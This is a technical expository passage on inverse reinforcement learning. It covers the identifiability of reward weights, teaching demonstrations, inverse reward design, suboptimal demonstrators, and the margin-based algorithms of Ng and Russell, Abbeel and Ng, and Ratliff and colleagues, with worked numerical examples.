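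The two versions give different constraints if an agent at A in the three-option example can either stay or move to B for good. The expert still goes to C, but its policy also specifies staying at A. Going to A and then to B collects (0.9, 8.1), a weighted average of (9, 0) and (0, 9), so this new option does not tighten the start-distribution constraints. The per-state version also compares the two actions at A, where an agent collects (10, 0) by staying and (1, 9) by moving, so w₁ must be at least w₂. This raises the lower bound on w₁/w₂ from 2/3 to 1 and leaves the upper bound at 3/2.

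The extra constraint comes from a choice the expert never has to make, so demonstrations cannot show it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh note that assuming a demonstration reveals the whole policy can be unrealistic when some states are unreachable. Their method uses only the expert's occupancy measure, which contains the same information as the start-distribution version.

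### What the constraints leave open

The zero weight vector satisfies every inequality, so the constraints allow a degenerate solution in which every policy is optimal. They also do not determine the overall scale of the weights.

The constraints also leave the weights undetermined along some directions. If v·μ(π) is the same for every available policy, adding v to w changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so w + v is feasible whenever w is. Amin and colleagues point out that in a fixed environment a learner may never recover the weights along such a direction, whatever the expert does.

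A combination of features that is constant creates an invisible direction in the weights. In the driving simulator, exactly one of the five position indicators equals 1 in any state, so they always sum to 1. Adding 0.01 to all five weights adds 0.01 to every reward and doesn't change which policies are preferred. Only the differences between the position weights matter, so the right lane's weight of 0.0318 means nothing by itself. A feature for the car's speed would also be useless in this simulator, because the car always travels at 25 metres per second.

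Potential shaping produces invisible directions that are harder to notice. Choose any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The discounted sum of these additions along a trajectory is

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping terms, everything cancels except the potential of the first state, which does not depend on the policy. For a linear reward, this creates ambiguity only when some weighted sum of the features equals a shaping term, averaged over next states. In a navigation task, for example, let h(s) be minus the distance left to the destination, and suppose one of the features is γh(s′) − h(s). Every route gives the same discounted total of this feature, equal to the distance at the start, even if the driver goes round in circles. Demonstrations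 therefore can never reveal its weight, even though the feature looks like a sensible measure of progress at each step.

With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the weights can express every potential, so the ambiguity is large. If some policy can reach every state, the invisible directions are exactly the shaping terms (including a constant reward, which comes from a constant potential). This is because occupancy measures satisfy one flow equation per state and can otherwise vary in all directions. A reward that gives every occupancy measure the same value must then be a weighted sum of the left-hand sides of those equations, and such a sum is a shaping term. The grid has 65,536 state-action pairs and 16,384 states, so a quarter of the dimensions of its reward table are invisible.

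A small feature set removes much of this ambiguity. When the grid has only 64 region features, which ignore the action, a shaping term can match a weighted sum of them only if the average potential of the next state is the same for all four actions. If an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, this condition makes neighbouring cells' potentials equal, starting from the corners, until all cells have the same potential. The only shaping change that the 64 weights can still express is adding the same amount to every weight. This reduction in ambiguity comes entirely from the assumption that the reward is linear in these features, not from the demonstrations. If the expert's true reward varies within regions, the cone may be empty or contain only misleading weights.

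Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when behaviour narrows it down without determining it. They note that Ng and Russell characterised the ambiguity only for optimal policies and for rewards that depend on the current state alone. If the reward can also depend on the next state, behaviour leaves more of it undetermined, because only the reward's average over possible next states affects a policy's value. Skalse and Abate aim to find out what people want, and the ambiguity matters more for that than for imitation.

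The ambiguity also depends on the assumed link between rewards and behaviour. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, study a class of decision problems in which the policy uniquely determines the cost function (the reward with its sign reversed). Ordinary MDPs with an optimal expert do not have this property.

### Choosing demonstrations to narrow the cone

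A teacher who knows the true weights can use the half-spaces to tell which demonstrations are worth giving. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. They call the set of feasible weights for a policy its behavioural equivalence class. A demonstration also has such a class, defined by only the one-step inequalities for the state-action pairs it contains. This class is at least as large as the policy's, because the demonstration's inequalities are a subset of the policy's.

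One example is a grid of six cells, one grey and the rest white, with a goal in the upper left corner. The optimal policy avoids the grey cell even from the top right corner, where this means taking a longer route. For this policy to be optimal, both colours must have negative weights, with grey's low enough to justify the detour. A demonstration from a less useful starting cell shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two could be equal. A demonstration from the top right corner narrows the weights to the same set as the whole policy does.

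To choose demonstrations in the general case, Brown and Niekum first compute all the half-spaces for the optimal policy and use linear programming to discard those that the others imply. They then repeatedly pick the demonstration that adds the most missing half-spaces. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picked demonstrations that reduced the estimated volume of the cone. Volume is a poor measure because it can be zero even when a large set of weights remains. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the resulting inequalities point in opposite directions and force an equality. This flattens the cone to zero volume, so the method stops, even though many weights may still be possible.

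Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features. Their method chose 17 state-action pairs on average and took about one second. The learner chose a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The volume method, which estimated volumes from ten million random points, chose 8 pairs and took nearly three hours. With those pairs, the learner chose a wrong action in 19 per cent of states.

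The theory relies on the claim that a learner loses nothing by optimising any weights in the policy's class, as long as the reward is not constant. This is true inside the cone but can fail on its boundary. In the three-option example, weights (0.6, 0.4) give A and C the same value, 5.4, so they are feasible for an expert who chose C. A learner with these weights might choose A, and if the expert's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), it would then get 0.9 less value than the expert. A learner therefore has a good reason to avoid the cone's boundary as well as the zero vector.

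Brown and Niekum also built a learning algorithm that assumes a good teacher chose its demonstrations. It works out what such a teacher would have shown under each candidate reward, and scores a reward higher if the actual demonstrations would have been a good choice for teaching it. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this algorithm needed fewer demonstrations than one that treated them as random samples of optimal behaviour.

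*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) use the same cones to choose demonstrations that should help a person work out a robot's reward weights. This approach assumes that people learn from demonstrations in roughly the way an IRL algorithm does.

### Combining several tasks

Demonstrations in one environment may constrain a direction of the weights that demonstrations in another leave unconstrained. Amin and colleagues study a learner that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern for courteous driving, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car.

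The known reward fixes the scale of the unknown one. Doubling someone's concern for courtesy doesn't change their behaviour if courtesy is all they care about, but if they also care about parking space, it changes how much of it they would give up to be courteous. Changing the environment also helps identify the unknown reward, because a reward that acts as a shaping term under one set of transition probabilities generally does not under another. Amin and colleagues prove that two state rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant.

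If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the reward in each state by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In each state, the learner lets the person choose between staying for ever and moving to a reference state where the total reward is zero, and it adds a known penalty c for being in the state where the person stays. If the person stays, the unknown reward there is at least c, and if the person leaves, it is at most c. One demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, because the start distribution covers them all. If the unknown rewards are between −1 and 1, seven such tasks are enough to find each to within 0.01, however many states there are.

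A learner usually cannot choose its tasks. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the person gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate weights and acts optimally for the weights c at its centre. Let r be the known weights of the task, μ_E the feature expectations of the person's optimal policy, and μ those of the learner's. When the learner makes a mistake,

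(w\* + r)·(μ_E − μ) > ε and (c + r)·(μ_E − μ) ≤ 0,

where the second inequality holds because the learner's policy was optimal for c + r. Subtracting gives

(w\* − c)·(μ_E − μ) > ε.

The true weights therefore lie on a known side of a boundary through the ellipsoid's centre. The learner discards the half on the other side and fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, which limits the number of mistakes to 2k(k + 1)·log(4√k/ε) for k features. This limit does not depend on the number of states.

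For 15 features and ε = 0.01, on the normalised scale that Amin and colleagues use for values, this worst-case guarantee allows about 3,500 mistakes, far more than anyone would tolerate from a car. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k·log(1/ε). The guarantee limits mistakes, but the learner may never identify the weights. If the same task keeps arriving, the learner can act well after one demonstration, and it then learns nothing more about the person.

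### Features that never appeared in training

A reward written by hand can leave weights undetermined, just as demonstrations can. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes weights for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and who tests it only on maps without lava. When the robot later meets lava, the weight on lava is whatever the designer happened to write, and a robot that optimizes the weights as written may drive through it.

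They propose that the robot should treat the written weights, w̃, as evidence about the true weights w\*. The designer probably chose weights that led to good behaviour in the training environment. In their model, the probability of choosing w̃ is proportional to

exp( β w\*·μ̃ ),

where μ̃ is the robot's expected feature totals in training when it optimises w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. No training trajectory touches lava, so the lava component of μ̃ is zero for every possible w̃. The lava weight then drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was before seeing w̃. The written reward gives the robot an estimate of how the designer trades grass against dirt, and no information about lava.

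In a second experiment, two sensors always agree about the terrain during training. Behaviour in training therefore depends only on the sum of the weights on matching readings, and moving weight from one sensor to the other does not change it. In the test environment, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that follows the weights as written may head for the lava, because the designer had no reason to notice how the weight was divided between the sensors.

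Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot cautious by having it plan for the worst case among reward weights sampled from its posterior distribution. In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, it avoided the lava much more reliably than a robot that simply maximised the written reward. This also worked when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 numbers for each cell, if the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did worse when the reward was based on a classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

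This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Worst-case planning can also depend on a feature's zero point, even though adding a constant to a feature does not change which policy is optimal for any given weights. Suppose that a designer shifts the features so that one of two actions has all its features equal to zero. That action is then worth zero under every weight vector, and a cautious robot will choose it unless the other action is better under all of them. The robot therefore has to measure rewards against some reference point, and in a preliminary comparison the average feature totals from training worked best. The method also needs features that can express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it to fail if the features are the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, because no weighted sum of those is likely to be close to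 what the designer wants.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

If the expert is not quite optimal, the half-spaces may exclude the true weights. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax the constraints to allow for this. They suppose that each demonstrator comes with a declared bound ε on how far its policy falls short of the optimum. For a linear reward, the constraints become

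w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ −ε for every policy π.

These inequalities no longer define a cone, because shrinking any w far enough satisfies them. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They then keep only the rewards that satisfy the constraints for every demonstrator.

Several suboptimal demonstrators can together reveal the best option even if none of them chooses it. In the three-option example, suppose that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that one demonstrator goes to A and another to B, each achieving a value within 1 of the optimum. C is worth 5.4 under any such weights, so A and B must each be worth at least 4.4. A is worth 9w₁ and B is worth 9w₂, so both weights must be at least 0.489, and neither can exceed 0.511. A and B can then each be worth at most 4.6, so C must be the best option.

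To avoid checking every policy, Kim and colleagues introduce an extra unknown number v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a, where the sum is over next states s′.

Any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as high as the optimal value in every state. If the average of v over the start distribution is within ε of the demonstrator's value, the demonstrator must be within ε of the optimum. Conversely, when the demonstrator is that good, the optimal values themselves satisfy all the inequalities. The whole problem is then a linear programme with one inequality for each state-action pair and one for each demonstrator. (Kim and colleagues rescale values by 1 − γ, so their ε is on that scale.)

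Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set always shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its declared ε, in state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. They also bound how far the truly optimal policy can be from optimal under any remaining reward. This bound is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal policy's occupancy measure and the same weighted average of their declared ε values is small.

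These guarantees require the declared bounds to be correct. If the two demonstrators in the example had each claimed to be within 0.5 of the optimum, both weights would have to be at least 0.544, which is impossible because they sum to 1. A mistaken bound could also leave a nonempty set that excludes the true reward, and the error could not then be detected from the inequalities. A constant reward satisfies the constraints for any number of demonstrators, so Kim and colleagues still need a rule for choosing a reward from the set.

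## Choosing weights by the largest margin

One way to choose among feasible weights w is to pick those with the largest margin, which is the value of the expert's policy minus the value of the best other policy. The zero vector gives every policy the same value, so its margin is zero, and any weights that give the expert's policy a strictly higher value than every other policy have a larger margin. But doubling w doubles the margin, so the method must also limit the size of w.

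### Linear programs that make deviations costly

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell compare the expert's action in each state with the best alternative. When the learner knows the expert's whole policy, the optimality condition is (P_a₁ − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every other action a, where V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Each entry of (P_a₁ − P_a)V is the value that the agent loses, measured at the next step, by deviating once from the expert's policy. Ng and Russell take the smallest such loss in each state, add these up, and subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards:

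maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_a₁ − P_a)V](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|,

where the minimum is over the actions other than the expert's. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed a fixed cap in absolute value.

The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but a standard substitution turns the problem into a linear program. For each state, it adds an unknown t(s) that must be no larger than the loss from any alternative action. Maximising the sum of the t(s) makes each one equal to the smallest loss at the optimum. A second unknown, at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), replaces the absolute value in the same way.

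The three-option example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the expert goes to C, each of A, B and C has its own unknown reward, and the cap is 1. Staying in a state forever is worth ten times its reward, and only the start state offers a real choice, so the objective is

10 · min(R_C − R_A, R_C − R_B) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B| + |R_C|).

If λ is below 5, the best solution is R_C = 1 and R_A = R_B = −1. Between 5 and 10, it is R_C = 1 and R_A = R_B = 0, because lowering R_A and R_B from 0 to −1 would increase the margin by 10 but the penalty by 2λ. Above 10, every reward is zero. A moderate penalty gives a simpler reward, but a large one brings back the degenerate solution. The Gradient explains that the penalty adds up absolute values to encourage a reward that is nonzero in only a few states.

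Neither nonzero solution looks much like the reward from weights (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 at A and B and 0.6 at C. Maximising the margin exaggerates how much better the expert's choice is, and the demonstration contains no information that could correct this.

Ng and Russell tested the program on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner, and the upper right corner is an absorbing goal, which the agent never leaves. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but each action has a 30 per cent chance of producing a random move instead. Given the optimal policy, the program had to recover 25 rewards. A larger λ gave a simpler estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by Shaz-5, repeated the experiment and obtained a reward close to the true one. However, the true reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, which is the kind of reward the penalty favours.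 The experiment does not show how the method performs when many states have small rewards.

### Sampled states and trajectories

Ng and Russell's second algorithm, for large or infinite state spaces, uses a linear reward and checks only a sample of states. This creates a new difficulty. There may be no nonzero w for which the expert's action is best in every sampled state, because the features may be unable to express such a reward. Martin's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe the remedy, which is to allow violations and count them double. If x is the advantage of the expert's action over the best alternative in a state, that state contributes

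p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and 2x if x < 0.

Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, violations count double. An advantage of 3 in one state therefore outweighs a violation of 1 in another (3 − 2 = 1), but not a violation of 2 (3 − 4 = −1). The problem is still a linear program, because the smaller of two linear functions can be expressed with linear constraints when it is being maximized. The only limit on the size of the weights is that each must lie between −1 and 1.

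Ng and Russell used this algorithm on the mountain-car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The true reward was −1 per step until the car reached the top. They let the reward depend only on the car's position, as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped features spaced along the track, and recovered a nearly constant negative reward. This favours the fastest route because the penalties stop when the car reaches the top. In a task that never ends, a constant reward would make every policy equally good.

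The third algorithm needs only the expert's trajectories. It compares their value with the value of whole policies, because the trajectories don't show what the expert would do in most states and so its action can't be tested in each one. The algorithm starts with a random policy. In each iteration, it solves a linear program for weights that favour the expert over every policy found so far, finds the optimal policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list.

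In the three-option example, suppose the expert goes to C and the first random policy goes to A. The difference in feature expectations is (−3.6, 5.4), so the program picks w = (−1, 1), and the optimal policy for those weights goes to B. With both A and B on the list, the program maximises

p(−3.6w₁ + 5.4w₂) + p(5.4w₁ − 3.6w₂),

and the solution is (1, 1), for which the optimal policy goes to C.

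### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Abbeel and Ng kept this structure, changed the program that chooses the weights, and proved that the loop stops. Their algorithm starts from any policy π₀ and its feature expectations μ₀, and iteration i has three steps:

1. Among weights of length at most 1, find the w that maximises the smallest of w·(μ_E − μⱼ) over all the policies found so far. Call the maximum t.
2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
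3. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), compute or estimate its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Step 1 measures the margin over the closest rival, whereas Ng and Russell added up the margins over all rivals. Step 1 also limits w differently, requiring w₁² + … + wₖ² ≤ 1. Because this condition is quadratic, step 1 is a quadratic program, which is somewhat harder to solve than a linear program.

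The same problem arises in classification. A support vector machine takes two sets of labelled points and finds the flat boundary that separates them with the widest gap. If we label μ_E as +1 and every μⱼ as −1, then w is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. Any software for training support vector machines can therefore carry out step 1.

The margin t is also the distance from μ_E to μ̄, the point closest to μ_E among all weighted averages of the μⱼ. No w of length at most 1 can give a margin larger than ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂, because the smallest of the w·(μ_E − μⱼ) is at most their weighted average, w·(μ_E − μ̄). The w of length 1 that points from μ̄ towards μ_E reaches this limit, because no μⱼ lies further than μ̄ in that direction. So if t ≤ ε, some mixture of the policies already found has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Its value is then within ε of the expert's for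 every w of length at most 1, including the unknown w\*.

When the loop stops, Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to obtain a policy from the list. Another quadratic program can compute the closest mixture, or a person can examine the policies and choose one. The stopping condition guarantees that for every w of length at most 1, the list contains a policy worth at least w·μ_E − ε. That policy depends on w, so we can't tell which one is right without knowing w\*. The person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies, because the closest mixture never requires more.

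The list has to include every earlier policy. In the three-option example, suppose the learner separated the expert only from the learner's latest policy. Starting from A, it would choose w in the direction (−3.6, 5.4) and find B. Separating the expert from B gives the direction (5.4, −3.6), for which A is optimal, so the learner would alternate between A and B and never reach C.

### Replacing the quadratic program with a projection

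Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program. The learner keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at μ₀ and stands for a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of this vector. After finding the optimal policy for w, with feature expectations μ′, the learner moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ′:

μ̄_new = μ̄ + c(μ′ − μ̄), where c = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖₂².

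When μ_E is attainable, c is between 0 and 1. The new point then represents a mixture that follows the new policy with probability c and the old mixture otherwise.

For an expert who goes to C and a learner that starts with A, the steps are these:

| μ̄ | w = μ_E − μ̄ | Distance t | Optimal policy for w | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | (−3.6, 5.4) | 6.49 | B | 0.5 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.27 | C | 1 |
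| (5.4, 5.4) | (0, 0) | 0 | | |

The first step finds B, and the midpoint of the line from A to B is the point on it closest to the expert's feature expectations. The weights at that point are equal, which makes C the best option. C's feature expectations match the expert's exactly, so the learner can discard A and B.

None of the three weight vectors is an estimate of w\*. The first has a negative weight on the first feature, although every nonzero weight vector that makes C optimal has two positive weights. The last is the zero vector. The algorithm uses μ_E but not w\*, so it would produce the same three vectors for any true weights under which the expert prefers C. Each w is the direction in which the learner's current mixture differs from the expert, and that difference shrinks as the mixture improves.

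### How many iterations the loop needs

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The proof shows that each new policy reduces the distance to μ_E by at least a certain proportion.

Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and D the distance from μ̄ to the new point μ′. The new policy is optimal for w = μ_E − μ̄, so if μ_E is attainable, μ′ lies at least as far as μ_E in the direction of w:

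(μ_E − μ̄)·(μ′ − μ̄) ≥ (μ_E − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) = d².

By Pythagoras, the squared distance from μ_E to the line through μ̄ and μ′ is d² minus the square of (μ_E − μ̄)·(μ′ − μ̄)/D. The inequality above makes this at most

d²(1 − d²/D²).

Every feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so D is at most √k/(1 − γ). While d is still greater than ε, each iteration therefore multiplies the distance by at most

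√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²).

The first distance is also at most √k/(1 − γ). The bound follows from counting the multiplications needed to bring this distance down to ε. The quadratic programming version does at least as well per iteration because it uses the closest point among all mixtures, not just those on one line.

With the constants included, this argument gives a bound of about 260,000 iterations for 64 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.05. The bound is loose because the proof assumes the slowest rate of progress throughout, while the distance shrinks faster when it is large. The inequality for one step implies that 1/d² grows by at least (1 − γ)²/k per iteration, so k/((1 − γ)²ε²) iterations are always enough. This removes the logarithm and lowers the bound to 25,600, still far more than the algorithm needed in practice. Abbeel and Ng plotted 30 iterations of both versions on the 128 by 128 grid,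 averaged over 40 runs, and ran 30 iterations for each driving style. The two versions converged at similar rates on the grid, with the projection version slightly ahead.

An iteration can take a long time because step 3 solves a complete reinforcement learning problem. Syed and colleagues later replaced the loop with a single linear program and reported running times up to two orders of magnitude shorter.

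### How many demonstrations it needs

The iteration bound assumes that the learner knows μ_E. With only m trajectories, it has to use the average μ̂_E instead. Abbeel and Ng proved that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof splits ε in half. One half covers the error in μ̂_E and the other covers the learner's distance from μ̂_E when the loop stops. For a single feature, the total along a trajectory, multiplied by 1 − γ, lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

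P( (1 − γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

The probability that at least one of the k features is off by more than τ is at most k times the bound for a single feature, or 2k·exp(−2τ²m). If every component of μ̂_E is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the whole vector is within ε/2, so the proof sets τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Requiring the probability bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound on m.

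The published proof covers the case where some policy attains μ̂_E exactly. When none does, Abbeel and Ng's longer proof shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the learner's performance can drop further, by an amount at most proportional to the largest residual.

For k = 64, ε(1 − γ) = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 402,000 trajectories. In the grid experiment, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. The experiment used γ = 0.99, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction instead. Each of the 64 regions had a 10 per cent chance of getting a random nonzero weight, and the weights were then rescaled to add up to 1. The results were averaged over 20 such grids.

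Much of the gap arises because the bound treats the 64 features as if each could vary independently over its full range. On the grid, the agent is always in exactly one region, so the 64 rescaled totals add up to 1. The average squared error of the whole vector is therefore at most 1/m, and 1,600 trajectories bring the root-mean-square error down to at most 0.025, half the tolerance. The bound also covers the worst possible w\*, whereas only about six of the 64 weights in these grids were nonzero. When Abbeel and Ng specified which weights were nonzero, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations.

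The way they measured performance also improved the results. They used the true reward to pick the best policy on the final list, which a real learner could not do. A randomly chosen policy from the same list might have scored much lower, and the guarantee for a single policy is only that a good one is on the list.

### Five driving styles

In the driving simulator, the demonstrator showed five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. Besides "nice", they were "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), "right lane nice" (stay in the right lane and leave the road to avoid cars there), "right lane nasty" (drive on the right-hand verge and return to the road to hit cars in the right lane) and "middle lane" (stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars). Some of the results for the four other styles were as follows:

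| Style | Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty | Collision | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Nasty | Middle lane | 0.4667 | 0.3196 | 0.0487 |
| Nasty | Right lane | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.0576 |
| Right lane nice | Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nice | Right lane | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | 0.0929 |
| Right lane nice | Off the road, right | 0.2908 | 0.2554 | 0.0081 |
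| Right lane nasty | Collision | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Right lane nasty | Right lane | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.0590 |
| Right lane nasty | Off the road, right | 0.7058 | 0.7334 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | Collision | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |
| Middle lane | Middle lane | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.8126 |

The learned policies recognisably reproduce the demonstrated driving styles, and the collision weight has opposite signs for the nice and nasty drivers. The match is weakest for the "nasty" style, where the learned policy spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47 per cent for the demonstrator, and hit cars slightly more often.

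The weights are hard to interpret. The "right lane nasty" driver spent 71 per cent of the time on the verge, yet the verge has a slightly lower weight than the right lane. The unprinted weights on the other nine distances may explain this. For "middle lane", the right lane has a weight of −0.5099 and the left lane −0.2765, although the demonstrator never entered either and so gave no evidence about which is worse.

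Abbeel and Ng selected each policy by inspection. They had not specified a true reward for any style, so they could not measure the policies' performance against one, and they describe the imitation as a qualitative success. The experiment shows that a list of about 30 policies contained one that a person would recognise as having the right style. It does not test whether the algorithm could have found that policy, or a good mixture, without a person choosing it.

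### Reward function or classifier

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes Abbeel and Ng's loop as a contest between a classifier and a learner. The classifier searches for a linear test that distinguishes the human's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner searches for behaviour that passes the test. Christiano thinks "reward function" is a reasonable name for the test, since it should converge on a standard for human-like performance, but he prefers "classifier". On this view, the weights in the driving experiment reflect what distinguished the demonstrator from the policies found so far.

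In his example of how this can go wrong, the human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. The classifier may then identify the human by whether the player collects stars. A learner trained to collect stars may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

The failure occurs because the learner cannot match the expert's feature expectations, and it can be just as bad when the learner can collect a few stars. Suppose that the human averages 5 points and 5 stars. The learner can play for points and get (5, 0), or chase stars and get (1, 3). The closest mixture to the human chases stars 60 per cent of the time and gets (2.6, 1.8), at a distance of 4. If only points matter, the learner has given up almost half of the score it could have had. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak when the distance is as large as 4.

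Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and change the demonstration, in this case by no longer collecting stars. If the classifier is linear, the human may be able to tell what it has learned by looking at its weights. In harder cases, the human and the learner may play so differently that the human has difficulty avoiding detection by the classifier.

He also writes that the method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of a mixture that matches μ_E exactly. But a person who picks one policy from the list may get one that outperforms the expert, because every policy after the first is optimal for some weights, and an imperfect expert's policy may not be optimal for any.

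### Margins scaled by a loss

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a method designed for mobile robots that plan routes across maps. A robot's sensors produce features for each cell of a map, such as elevation, slope and vegetation, but a planner needs a single cost for each cell. The method uses example routes on several maps to learn how to convert the features into costs, so that the robot can plan on new maps with new destinations.

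The expert must still beat every rival, but by an amount that depends on how bad the rival is. A loss L(π) measures how much a policy differs from the demonstration. It has to be a sum over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, for example the number of cells on the route that the teacher's route avoided. The weights solve

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + (C/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·μ_E⁽ⁱ⁾ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ⁽ⁱ⁾(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every policy π on every map i.

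Here n is the number of example maps, ζᵢ is the slack for map i, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. The paper also allows squared slack and a separate weight for each example. Abbeel and Ng's step 1 fixes the length of w and maximizes the margin, while this program fixes the margins and finds the shortest w that achieves them. The two are equivalent when all the losses are equal and there is no slack.

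In the three-option example, suppose that the expert goes to C and each discounted visit to A or B has a loss of 1. Going to A or to B then has a loss of 9, and without slack the constraints are

−3.6w₁ + 5.4w₂ ≥ 9 and 5.4w₁ − 3.6w₂ ≥ 9.

The shortest solution is w = (5, 5). If the designer decides that B is nearly as good as C and reduces B's loss to 0.9, the solution becomes (2.3, 3.2). C is now worth 29.7, B 28.8 and A 20.7. The demonstration is the same in both cases, so the ratio of the weights changes only because the designer's view of which mistakes are serious has changed.

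Slack makes the program solvable when no weights can satisfy all the constraints, such as when the expert took a slightly inefficient route. It also makes the zero vector a poor solution, since all policies are then tied and the slack has to cover the whole loss. In the example with equal losses, the solution is (0.9C, 0.9C) until C is large enough for the weights to reach (5, 5), so even a small penalty on slack gives weights under which the expert's choice is best. However, a bad demonstration still shifts the weights towards values that would justify it, and course slides from the University of Toronto list suboptimal experts as a weakness of the method.

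The program has a constraint for every policy, but Ratliff and colleagues show that a much smaller one is equivalent. They introduce an unknown value for each state, as in the linear program for suboptimal demonstrators, so that the number of constraints grows only with the number of state-action pairs and examples. Even this is too large for many maps, so they use a simpler procedure, the subgradient method. (A subgradient plays the part of the slope where a function has corners.) With unsquared slack and a single example, each step does the following:

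1. Add the loss to the current reward, so that cells off the teacher's route become more attractive than they should be.
2. Use a fast planner to find the best policy π for this altered reward.
3. Replace w with w − α(μ(π) − μ_E + λw), where α is the step size and λ controls how strongly the weights shrink towards zero.

If the planned route crosses more grass than the teacher's, the weight on grass falls, and if it uses less road, the weight on road rises. Step 2 deliberately makes the problem harder by giving wrong turns a bonus. A learner that can reproduce the teacher's route despite this bonus will do so more reliably without it.

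With a small constant step size, the weights quickly get close to the best solution and stay near it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, they converge to the solution, but more slowly. The method can also learn from one map at a time. If some w\* satisfies every constraint without slack, the total loss over n maps grows at most in proportion to ‖w\*‖₂·√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per map tends to zero. This bound does not depend on the size of the maps.

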